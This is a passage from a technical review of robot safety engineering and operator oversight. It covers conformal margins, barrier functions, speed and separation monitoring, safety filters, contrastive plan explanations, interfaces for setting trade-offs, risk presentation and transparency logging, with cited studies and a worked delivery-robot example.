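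Zhou and colleagues also let the margin vary with the robot's state, so it can be narrower where errors are small. In simulation, a planner that ignored uncertainty never got a mobile robot past an obstacle safely and succeeded with a quadrotor in 40% to 45% of runs. Planners with conformal margins succeeded in all 100 runs in each setting, and the state-dependent margins let the robots pass closer to the obstacle. A hundred successes are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

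### Small probabilities over a whole mission

A robot that acts ten times a second takes 6,000 steps in a ten-minute trip. If failures at different steps are independent, the chances per trip are:

| Chance of failure per step | Chance of failure per trip |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.998 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.058 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.006 |
| 1 in 3 million | 0.002 |

The last row matches route C's collision probability. A conformal margin at that level would need about three million recorded errors, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

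A robot can miss the barrier condition without crashing. If it is 1.5 metres from a wall, for example, it usually has time to correct itself. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) therefore bounds the probability that the robot leaves the safe set at any point within $K$ steps. According to the same paper, a robot will eventually leave any bounded safe set if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, which is why *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) also uses finite-time probabilities. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) designs controllers that keep a robot safe for a finite number of steps with a chosen probability, and demonstrates them on a four-legged robot.

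Rare software failures also accumulate as a robot runs. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the solver missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second. When this happens, the robot repeats its previous command.

### Speed and separation monitoring

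Many industrial robots that share a workspace with people use speed and separation monitoring. The robot slows down as a person approaches, so that it can always stop before contact. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the terms of the protective distance:

$$S_p=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r.$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot at speed $v_r$. $T_r$ is the robot's reaction time, $T_s$ its stopping time and $S_s$ its braking distance. $C$ allows for how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

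The paper's example is a small arm that moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15 seconds. A person approaching at 0.8 m/s covers 18.4 cm in those 0.23 seconds. The robot covers 2.4 cm while reacting and about 2.3 cm while braking, if it slows evenly. Adding 8 cm for intrusion and 2 cm for each of two measurement errors gives a protective distance of about 35 cm. If the person approached at 1.6 m/s, the distance would be 53 cm.

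Parma and colleagues turn this rule into a speed limit. They assume the person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the robot has the same reaction time, braking and 0.25-metre minimum as in the wall example. The robot may then move at 1.41 m/s when the person is 2 metres away and at 0.56 m/s at 1 metre, and it must stop at 0.49 metres. If the person were known to be standing still, the robot could move at 1.6 m/s at 1 metre. Assuming everyone is walking towards the robot therefore cuts its speed at that distance by about two thirds.

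An alternative is a barrier function that uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest distance between the person and the robot during a stop. Its developers compared controllers on a simulated 15,000-second pick-and-place task, using recorded human movements.

| Controller | Laps | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard monitoring | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, limited detours | 789 | 92.9% |
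| Barrier function, free detours | 994 | 62.9% |

A lap accomplishes little if the arm misses its pick-up point, so the version with limited detours is probably the most productive. The comparison doesn't show that this version is as safe as standard monitoring. In a test on a real arm, the robot sometimes kept moving towards a person who was already too close, because it couldn't reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance, which would reduce the productivity gain.

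*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) sizes the protective zone from records of where operators stand. The calculated zone is only a proposal for people to review in a risk assessment. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes safety-related downtime as a major source of variation in cycle times and predicts safety slowdowns so that factories can schedule around them.

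### What the Safe-ROS proofs covered

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a filter built for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot navigates with standard packages from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework for connecting a robot's programs. A separate program reads the laser scanner and requests a stop when an obstacle is within 5 cm. A third program, between the navigation software and the wheels, forwards each speed command but sends zero speed after a stop request.

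Benjumea and colleagues used model checking to prove that the stopping program satisfies

$$\mathrm{G}(\mathit{too\_close}\rightarrow\mathrm{F}\,\mathit{stopped}).$$

The property is that whenever the program believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. A proof in Dafny, a language for verified software, shows that a model of the forwarding program outputs zero speed after a stop request and otherwise leaves commands unchanged.

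The proofs do not cover the laser scanner, the ROS messaging, the operating system or the robot's overall safety. They also set no deadline, so "eventually" could mean after a collision. With the reaction time and braking from the wall example, a robot could stop within 5 cm only at 0.25 m/s or slower. The prototype's navigation and safety programs also share a computer and a scanner, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two programs in a final system.

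In laboratory tests with moved obstacles, the robot stopped every time. In simulation, the filter triggered so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software, and even after that it triggered several times. The stop also overrides commands to back away, so a robot that halts beside a fixed obstacle could presumably stay there until someone moves the robot.

### What filters do to the task

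Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, measured how much the choice of fallback matters. In their simulation, a robot arm carries an object past a battery, and the object could cause a short circuit if it comes close to both terminals at once. They counted a hazard when the object came within 20 mm of both terminals.

Task success fell from 45% to 15% when the filter's fallback was to hold the arm still. The filter rejected about 21% of the policy's actions with this fallback, probably because the arm stayed where the policy kept proposing the same forbidden move, a form of deadlock. Retreating from the terminals instead reduced rejections to 2%, preserved nearly all of the task success, and left slightly less hazard than holding.

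Making the smallest possible correction left much more hazard because it kept the object near the edge of the forbidden region. Cao and colleagues compared the fallbacks at only one margin for each rule, so a wider margin might have reduced this hazard. With one version of the rule and retreat as the fallback, measurement errors of about 10 mm in the object's size raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 12%. Errors twice as large in the terminals' positions raised it only to 9.4%. Size errors had a greater effect because underestimating the object's size makes both clearances look too large.

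A filter can also push a learned policy into situations that its training didn't cover. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this on a real arm with an obstacle on the direct path. On one task, putting a sponge in a basket, a vision-language-action model without a filter collided in every run and succeeded in 30%. A barrier filter ended the collisions, but success fell to 5%. Huang and colleagues then trained the model on the same number of demonstrations with more varied routes around obstacles, and success with the filter rose to 75%. The filter was still necessary, since this model collided in 35% of runs without it.

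| Task and safeguard | Task success, without → with | Runs with harm or hazard, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Sponge: filter only | 30% → 5% | 100% → 0% |
| Sponge: filter and varied training | 30% → 75% | 100% → 0% |
| Battery: hold still | 45% → 15% | 27% → 4% |
| Battery: retreat | 45% → 43% | 27% → 2% |
| Battery: smallest correction | 45% → 47% | 27% → 14% |

The sponge figures come from 20 runs per setting and the battery figures from 192. The two hazards are too different to rank the filters against each other, but within each experiment the loss depended heavily on what surrounded the filter. Every success without the filter included a collision, so the fall from 30% to 5% overstates the loss. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead trains the policy with the filter switched on, so that it learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

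### When stopping is dangerous

Many filters stop the robot as a fallback, but stopping can also cause an accident. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall. Benjumea and colleagues note that their inspection robot could stop near a hazard, and they call for a fuller definition of safe states and recovery procedures.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers approve an exit state for each action in advance, then test the robot by withdrawing its permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with the approved exit. For a delivery robot halfway across a road, the approved exit might be the far kerb. A predictive filter could store the route there as its fallback, but it would have to check that the route was clear before the robot left the pavement.

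## Explaining a plan by the alternatives it rejected

Planners and filters determine what a robot does, but the operator still decides whether to accept it. Suppose the delivery robot proposes route C, and its screen shows 10 minutes and a 0.002 chance of collision. Even if both figures are right, the operator can't tell from them whether C is a good choice. An operator who would accept 100 minutes of delay to avoid one collision should prefer route A, because its weighted sum is 9.0, lower than C's 10.2. But the screen doesn't show A, and in a real building with thousands of possible paths, the operator can't work out the alternatives by hand.

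A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one option rather than a particular alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses the example of a vehicle that drove down road A. Asking why it did so means asking why it didn't take another road. To answer, one works out what would have happened on the other road; for example, the trip might have been longer.

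An explanation can fail by contrasting the plan with the wrong alternative. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked him why he robbed banks, he explained why he chose banks over other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

### Finding an alternative to show

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a method that finds alternatives automatically for a planner that minimises a weighted sum. Their example is an indoor robot that has to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of people's way. The method has three steps:

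1. **Describe each objective in terms the user knows.** Collisions are an expected count and travel time is in minutes. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so a total score would mean little to a user. The software instead counts the places where the robot would be not intrusive, somewhat intrusive or very intrusive.
2. **Search for an efficient alternative that improves one objective noticeably.** The software repeats this search for each objective in turn.
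3. **State the gain, the loss and the refusal.** The software fills in a sentence template with the differences between the two plans. If no plan improves an objective, it reports that the objective is already at its best value.

For the second step, let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected total of objective $i$ under policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the robot's chosen policy. The designer sets the smallest improvement worth showing, $\delta_i$, and the software solves

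$$\min_\pi\ \sum_{j\ne i}k_jJ_j(\pi)+k_i'J_i(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\le J_i(\pi^*)-\delta_i.$$

The $k_j$ are the planner's own weights, and $k_i'$ is a small weight on the objective the search is improving. This is a constrained MDP restricted to deterministic policies, which are easier to describe to a user. The limit can also be soft, so the software may return a smaller improvement at a penalty.

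Suppose the delivery robot's weight is 200 minutes per collision, so it chooses C. No route has fewer expected collisions, so the software reports that C is already the best on that objective. If $\delta$ for time is 5 minutes, the alternative may take at most 5 minutes, and only A qualifies. The template then gives:

> I could save 6 minutes by taking route A instead, but that would add 0.048 expected collisions. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions.

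The operator can work out from the refusal that the robot's weight is at least 125 minutes per collision, although the explanation doesn't state it.

The size of $\delta$ can change what the operator concludes. With $\delta$ at 1 minute, both A and B are fast enough, and the search returns B because it has fewer expected collisions than A. The explanation would then say that B saves 3 minutes compared with C but adds 0.028 expected collisions. An operator who counts a collision as 110 minutes would agree that C is better than B, and might approve C. But at that rate A is better than C, because it saves 6 minutes and adds expected collisions worth only 5.3 minutes. Sukkerd and colleagues recommend making $\delta$ large enough for the plans to differ visibly, but they leave its size open and suggest that it could come from a user's question.

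### Did the explanations help people judge plans?

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. The remaining 99 each judged three delivery plans, which gave 297 answers. Participants received a list of prices for travel time ($1 per second), collisions and intrusiveness. They then decided whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

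Half of the plans were the best for the participant's prices. The planner produced the other half using different priorities, chosen at random. The control group of 49 participants saw each plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw explanations that contrasted the plan with one to three alternatives.

Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, or $p/(1-p)$. People with explanations were therefore not 3.8 times as likely to be right, although Sukkerd and colleagues describe the result that way in their discussion. Their statistical model implies these probabilities of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

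| Robot's priorities | Plan and figures only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

The probability of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.3 when the robot's priorities matched the person's and 1.7 when they differed. Operators most need to notice a problem when the priorities differ, but in that case people who saw only the plan and its figures did slightly worse than the 50% they would get by guessing.

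Without explanations, people's confidence averaged about 2.8 out of 4 whether or not the priorities matched, so it didn't indicate when they were likely to be wrong. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.09 to 0.74), a moderate effect. A combined score, which rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised confidence in wrong ones, rose by 1.72 points on a scale from −4 to 4. The extra confidence was therefore mostly justified, but people with explanations still misjudged about a quarter of the plans that didn't suit them.

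Participants had assigned preferences, so they could score each plan with a calculator. A real operator may not know how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a collision, and the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would help such a person decide. The control group also had no figures for any alternative, so a plain table of them might have worked as well as the written explanations.

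### Letting the user choose the alternative

Users can also propose the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a "why not" question as a temporary constraint. If the user asks why the robot didn't take route A, the planner makes a new plan that has to use A and compares it with the original, without changing its model of the world. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) extends the comparison to robots that can't observe everything. In one example, a robot finds a hidden target about twice as often on the planner's path as on the user's.

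In *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024) tested what-if questions about schedules for household appliances and a battery, with electricity prices that changed every hour. Of the 128 people whose answers they analysed, 65 were in a control group that only reviewed the schedules. The other 63 had to ask at least five questions about each schedule, such as what would happen if the washing machine ran at another time. They then saw the new schedule beside the old one, with the change in the bill.

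People who could ask questions were more satisfied with the schedules for both of the study's fictional households (5.72 vs. 5.34 out of 7 for one, 5.63 vs. 5.02 for the other). They did not rate their understanding significantly higher for either household (p = 0.055 and 0.169). These are all self-ratings, so they don't show whether anyone could recognise a bad schedule. The planner also took about two minutes on average to answer each question, which is too slow for an operator whose robot is waiting at a kerb.

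*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave 22 participants the harder job of checking plans for a simulated rescue team of four robots. Four of the six plans used data with deliberate errors, such as a wrong speed or carrying capacity. All participants could propose a different assignment of robots to tasks and receive a contrastive explanation. Eleven participants saw only a table of time differences, while the other 11 also saw the robot capabilities and task requirements behind those differences.

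In one example, a user asks why the plan sends the ambulance, rather than the dump truck, to clear some debris. The table shows only that the user's alternative would take about 17 minutes longer. The fuller explanation also lists the ambulance's speed as 40 metres per second. The correct speed is 8, and an operator who sees the figure might notice the mistake.

Participants with the fuller explanations fixed 62.7% of the planted errors, compared with 29.5% for those with the table. But both groups were usually wrong about whether their final plan was correct, judging it correctly in only 18.2% of cases with the fuller explanations and 22.7% with the table. Most scenarios still contained at least one error at the end, so many of the wrong judgements probably came from participants who thought they had fixed every error. The groups were small, and there was no group without explanations.

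### Asking questions in conversation

A language model can let people ask questions in their own words. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) used one to translate between the user and conventional planning software, which still computed the conflicts between goals. The 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon by choosing among 19 goals, each worth a set number of points, that couldn't all be achieved. Of the participants, 65 picked questions from a menu and received template answers, while the other 66 used a chat.

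The chat group averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27 and the menu group 20.5. The difference was not significant, but people rated the chat as more helpful. Within the chat group, those who asked more questions scored higher, but this could be because more motivated people both asked more and scored higher. Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations because an earlier study had already found that such explanations helped.

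They checked 100 of the users' questions by hand and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly. They did not measure whether its summaries of the planner's answers were correct. This matters for a robot because a fluent summary could leave out the 0.048 extra collisions.

Learned policies are harder to explain because there may be no planner to query. According to *TREX* (2026), few methods explain learned policies with several objectives, and most of those summarise the totals for each objective or point out important states. The paper's method links the trade-offs to recurring patterns in the robot's behaviour.

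### When a faithful explanation is wrong

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the planner calculated. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) requires explanations to be faithful, and points out that a planner could otherwise give explanations that contradict its own model. But a faithful explanation can still misstate the real risk, because the planner's model may be wrong.

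Suppose rain makes route C slippery and raises its real chance of collision to 0.06, while A stays at 0.05. A is now both faster and safer. If the planner's model still has 0.002 for C, the software will produce the same explanation as before, including the figure of 0.048 extra collisions on A. An operator who reads it may trust C more than if the screen had shown no reasons. The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues couldn't detect this problem, because participants had to judge the plans by the planner's own figures.

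Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, studied a simulated robot that scouts buildings for danger before its human teammate decides whether to spend time putting on protective gear. The robot can report, for example, a 33% probability of injury without the gear. It calculates this from its sensor readings and its model of how reliable the sensors are, so if the model overstates the camera's reliability, the robot will report too low a risk. Some of the 220 participants worked with a robot whose faulty camera missed gunmen. Wang and colleagues report that explanations improved trust and team performance overall, but participants also found out whether the robot had been right each time they entered a building.

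That feedback may be essential. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people talked to AI advisers over repeated trials. Participants learned how far to rely on an adviser only when they were told the true answers. Otherwise, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

An operator gets very little feedback about rare collisions. If route C's real chance of collision were 0.02, ten times the stated figure, the robot would still have a 36% chance of making 50 trips without one.

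Explanations alone don't seem to make people better at rejecting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied a healthcare robot that contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to trust the robot too much whether it was more or less transparent, and many were likely to follow it even when they suspected a malfunction.

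One possible reason is that people take an explanation as a general sign of competence without weighing its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found this effect, and it recommends making users consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it.

Explanations don't always raise trust. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. One group got full explanations of each action, another got shorter contrastive ones, and a third got none. People trusted the systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot. Neither kind raised trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less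 confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

Winikoff suggests that long explanations may put people off, and that some contrastive explanations compared the system's action with an alternative nobody had expected. One explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. More trust was a good result because the systems in these scenarios behaved correctly, but the same increase would be a problem with a faulty robot.

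*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends telling people when a robot may fail, and warns that trust can grow through uneventful use even as the hardware wears out. For route C, the explanation could add that the 0.002 figure comes only from dry-weather trips. Schneider and colleagues' results give some reason to think that showing such inputs would help operators find mistakes. It wouldn't help with mistakes that nobody could recognise from the inputs, so someone still has to test the model against the outcomes of real trips.

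## Letting operators set and predict the trade-off

An operator who reads an explanation and disagrees with the robot's priorities needs a way to change them. Operators can state a trade-off in at least five ways, each of which requires different knowledge. In this table, the delivery robot must keep to a single route.

| What the operator states | Example | Route | What the operator needs to know |
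|---|---|---|---|
| A weight | 100 minutes per collision | A | How much delay is worth accepting to avoid a collision |
| A limit on risk | At most 0.03 per trip | B | How much risk is acceptable |
| A point on a displayed front | Picks from a list of A, B and C | Any | How to compare the results shown |
| A preferred range of outcomes | 6 to 8 minutes, risk of 0.02 to 0.04 | B | Roughly what the robot can achieve |
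| Comparisons between examples | Prefers C to A | C | Which of two examples is better |

Setting a risk limit is easier than setting a weight, but the operator can't tell from the limit alone how much time it adds. Lowering it from 0.03 to 0.02 adds three minutes to every trip. Displaying the Pareto front lets the operator see the added time, although a list of 1,000 routes would be hard to read. An operator who sets preferred ranges, which active inference represents as probability distributions, may ask for less than the robot could deliver.

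Comparing routes demands the least effort from operators, but software has to work out what their answers imply. Preferring route C to route A implies a weight above 125 minutes per collision. An operator who wants route B will prefer it to both A and C, but no single weight fits both answers, so software that assumes a weighted sum has to treat one of them as a mistake.

### Mixing objectives like colours

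*Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) compared four interfaces for choosing a robot's path across a map with obstacles and enemies. The objectives were to travel quickly, stealthily and safely. A planner first computed a set of Pareto-optimal paths, which the map showed in grey.

- **Palette:** each objective is a coloured dot, and the user drags colours together to make a mixture, such as half "quickly" and half "safely".
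- **Sliders:** each objective has a slider. The values always add up to 100, so moving one slider moves the others.
- **Prism:** the user points to a spot in a coloured triangle with one objective at each corner.
- **Waypoints:** the user draws a path and compares its scores with the best and worst on the front.

The palette, sliders and prism all turn a mixture into a path in the same way. The software rescales each objective so that the worst path on the front scores 0 and the best scores 1. It then treats the mixture as a direction and picks the path whose scores point in the closest direction. For time and safety, A scores (1, 0), B scores (0.5, 0.42) and C scores (0, 1). An even mixture therefore selects B, which no weighted sum could select.

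The percentages are easy to misread. The robot takes B at any safety share between about 27% and 68%, so moving a slider from 30% to 60% changes nothing, while moving it from 60% to 70% switches the robot to C and cuts expected collisions from 30 to 2 in 1,000 trips. What a setting does also depends on the other paths. If the planner found a three-minute route with a 0.2 chance of collision, the rescaling would change and an even mixture would select A. The interface should therefore show the expected time and collisions next to the mixture. In the study, "safely" only meant staying away from obstacles, so there was no collision probability to show.

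Shaikh and Goodrich tested the interfaces on 24 people, all but one of them university students. Participants read written commands describing what a commander wanted, such as a path that was both quick and safe. Accuracy measured how closely the direction of their mixture of objectives matched the intended one, not how often they chose the right path. Average accuracy was at least 90% with the palette, sliders and prism, and significantly lower with waypoints. Leaving the default equal mixture untouched would score about 82% on a command with two objectives.

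The palette and sliders took similar time and effort. Participants took longer to answer with the prism and found it more demanding, and waypoints took the longest. Participants rated the palette easiest to use, followed by the sliders. In *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues note that these colour-based designs wouldn't work for colour-blind people.

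A trade-off that suited the operator at departure may not suit them later. For example, if roadworks added four minutes to route B, route C would be both faster and safer. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) proposes that the robot prompt the operator at regular intervals, when its path no longer matches the chosen mixture, or when a better path becomes available on another side of an obstacle. The operator can also stop the robot at any time to change the route.

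### Learning weights from comparisons

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, developed a way to choose which pairs of paths to show people. It assumes that a person scores each path by a weighted sum $R$ and usually, but not always, picks the one with the higher score:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\frac{e^{R(x)}}{e^{R(x)}+e^{R(y)}}.$$

Suppose the software initially assigns a 50% probability to each of two possible values for the operator's weight, 100 and 200 minutes per collision, and scores each route by the negative of its weighted cost in minutes. If the operator picks C over A, the probability that the weight is 200 rises to 81%. Picking B over A instead would raise it only to 73%.

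To find informative questions, CRED samples several sets of weights that fit the answers so far and computes the best path for each. It then shows the pair of paths whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. It can also imagine different surroundings, such as gravel in place of grass on a path, because the real map may not offer an informative choice. For example, comparing A, B and C does little to show whether the weight is 200 or 2,000, since C is best at both.

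In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The tasks were carrying coffee across a table without passing over electronics and delivering food while avoiding asphalt roads. The results table gives the median correlation between the learned and correct scores, and the median rating of how easy it was to choose.

| Method | Coffee task | Delivery task | Ease, out of 7 |
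|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random paths in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Variations on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

CRED was significantly more accurate in every comparison except against random paths on the coffee task. People also reported a lower mental workload with it. But the instructions told them what to prefer, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for people who are unsure what they want. Six questions may also be too few, since the delivery task needed about 16 in simulation.

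Comparisons work less well when harm is rare. Participants saw paths drawn on a map, which didn't show the probability of a collision. Videos of real trips would hardly help, because 95% of trips on route A end without a collision. An operator comparing A with C would also need to see the risk figures.

Comparing two options at a time is quick but restrictive. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), seven of ten experts were dissatisfied with how much control a pairwise interface gave them. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) recommends pairwise comparison when decisions must be fast, and warns that people can misuse some list-based interfaces and give noisier answers.

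People can also show a robot what they want through demonstrations, but they may neglect one objective while concentrating on the others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method that looks for objectives that vary widely between demonstrations and has the robot ask about them. In a test with 12 people, the learned behaviour improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the neglected objective, and worsened by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations. The effect was small, and the robot always named the right objective, which it might not do in practice.

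### Showing small probabilities

Most of these methods work better if the operator understands the risk figures, but medical research suggests that many people won't. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that patients often regard a fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate. It also describes denominator neglect, the tendency to notice the first number in "2 in 1,000" and ignore the second. If a screen gave route A's risk as "5 in 100" and route C's as "2 in 1,000", A might look two and a half times as risky as C when it is 25 times as risky.

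Using the same number of trips for every route avoids this problem. It also lets the screen show time and collisions on the same basis:

| Route | Travel time in 1,000 trips | Expected collisions in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 hours | 50 |
| B | 117 hours | 30 |
| C | 167 hours | 2 |

An operator can see from this table that switching from C to A saves 100 hours and adds 48 collisions, or about one collision for every two hours saved. This is the same exchange rate of 125 minutes, expressed without decimals. If the collision figure for A came from only 100 test trips, the screen should also show that the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 110.

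The evidence for counts is good but indirect. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that doctors interpreted test results much better when they saw counts of people instead of conditional probabilities. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial of 329 people, participants found counts easier to understand than odds. They also judged the same test less accurate when they saw counts, so the format can change opinions as well as understanding.

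Pictures may help too. In *Words and numbers*, visual aids were the most popular format among medical students (56%) and journalism students (40%), although popularity doesn't prove that people understand them better. A robot's screen could show 1,000 dots for each route and colour in one for each expected collision. This would still need testing with robot operators, who see such figures many times a day and may stop reading them.

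### Acting as people expect

Explicable planning makes a robot act as people expect, so its behavior needs less explaining. But meeting those expectations can be dangerous when people don't know about a hazard. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, give the example of a robot handing over a box. The person expects it within easy reach, next to a cup of water, but may not be able to see that the cup is full. If it is, knocking it over could cause an electric shock.

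Earlier planners added predictability to the task cost with a weight, which put no limit on how much worse the robot's plan could become. Hanni and colleagues set a limit by using two MDPs, one for how the world works and one for how the person thinks it works. Let $V_R^\pi(s)$ and $V_H^\pi(s)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in the robot's model and the person's model. The planner solves

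$$\max_\pi V_H^\pi(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_R^\pi(s)\ge\delta\,V_R^*(s)\ \text{ for every state } s,$$

where $V_R^*$ is the best possible return in the robot's model and the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Because the limit applies in every state, it also holds at every step of the task. One policy may match expectations better from some states and another from others, so the solution is a Pareto set.

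The planner first removes every action that would break the limit even if the robot acted perfectly afterwards. An exact search then starts from the robot's best policy and changes one action at a time, abandoning a line of changes once it breaks the limit. Hanni and colleagues prove that the exact search finds the whole Pareto set and that a faster, greedy search finds one member of it. On a small grid beside a cliff with $\delta=0.90$, the exact search examined about 149,000 policies in 90 minutes, while the greedy search examined 19 in about a second. Larger problems required grouping similar states, and the guarantees then hold only if the states in each group should share an action.

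On the grid, the robot could walk safely along the edge, but the person believed it might slip. The planner moved it away from the edge without sending it on the longest detour. In a physical test, a person expected a robot to put a napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water restricted its arm. The robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin near the vase, away from her. It drove around to reach the plate with $\delta=0.85$, and moved the vase out of the way first with $\delta=0.80$.

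The limit applies to the total return, so it only weakly guarantees safety if the return also includes time. Suppose a delivery scores 100 points minus its weighted cost, with each collision counted as 200 minutes. Routes A, B and C then score 86, 87 and 89.6. A limit of $\delta=0.95$ allows any score above 85.12, so if people expect the robot to take the shortest route, it takes A. A's return is only 4% below the best, but its collision probability is 25 times C's. A separate cap on collisions would prevent this. Hanni and colleagues say their method can use a separate safety cost if the two models differ only in their rewards.

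The planner also needs an accurate model of what people expect. Hanni and colleagues assume it has one, and do not report testing whether people found the robot more predictable.

### What IEEE 7001 asks for

Bystanders and accident investigators need different information from operators. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft standard that sets separate transparency levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE (2021) published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021. The draft's levels for two of these audiences, in shortened form, are:

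| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | High-level decisions too, in a standard format |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions too |
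| 5 | Not defined | Tools for viewing the log |

For the public, the lowest level requires a robot to be recognisable as a machine, and higher levels cover warnings and the data the robot records. Certifiers need evidence of how the designer tested the system. Lawyers may also need records of the company's quality management and ethical risk assessment.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one audience, so a robot with only a manual could comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that claiming compliance without giving the levels would be misleading, and that developers should report the level for each audience. They recommend choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment. They also warn that explanations can make users overconfident and might reveal personal information.

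### What a decision log has to hold

*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* describes a proposal by Winfield and Jirotka for an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. The draft standard also calls for recorders but describes their contents only in general terms.

Suppose the delivery robot hits someone on route B. A level 2 log would show that it turned left, and a level 3 log would show that it had chosen B. At level 4, the log might add that B was the fastest route within a limit of 0.03. An investigator still couldn't tell that C would have taken only three minutes longer. To reconstruct the trade-off, the log would also need:

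- the routes the planner considered, with the time and risk it calculated for each;
- the weight, limit or other setting in force, who last changed it and when;
- the version of the model and the data behind the risk figures;
- what the operator saw and approved;
- any random choice between plans, and any action that a safety filter changed.

With these records, an investigator could calculate that choosing B over C saved 50 hours and added 28 expected collisions across 1,000 trips. The investigator could also check whether the operator had seen those figures. Recalculating the options after the accident would be less reliable, because the map or the model might have changed.

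### Who should be allowed to change the setting

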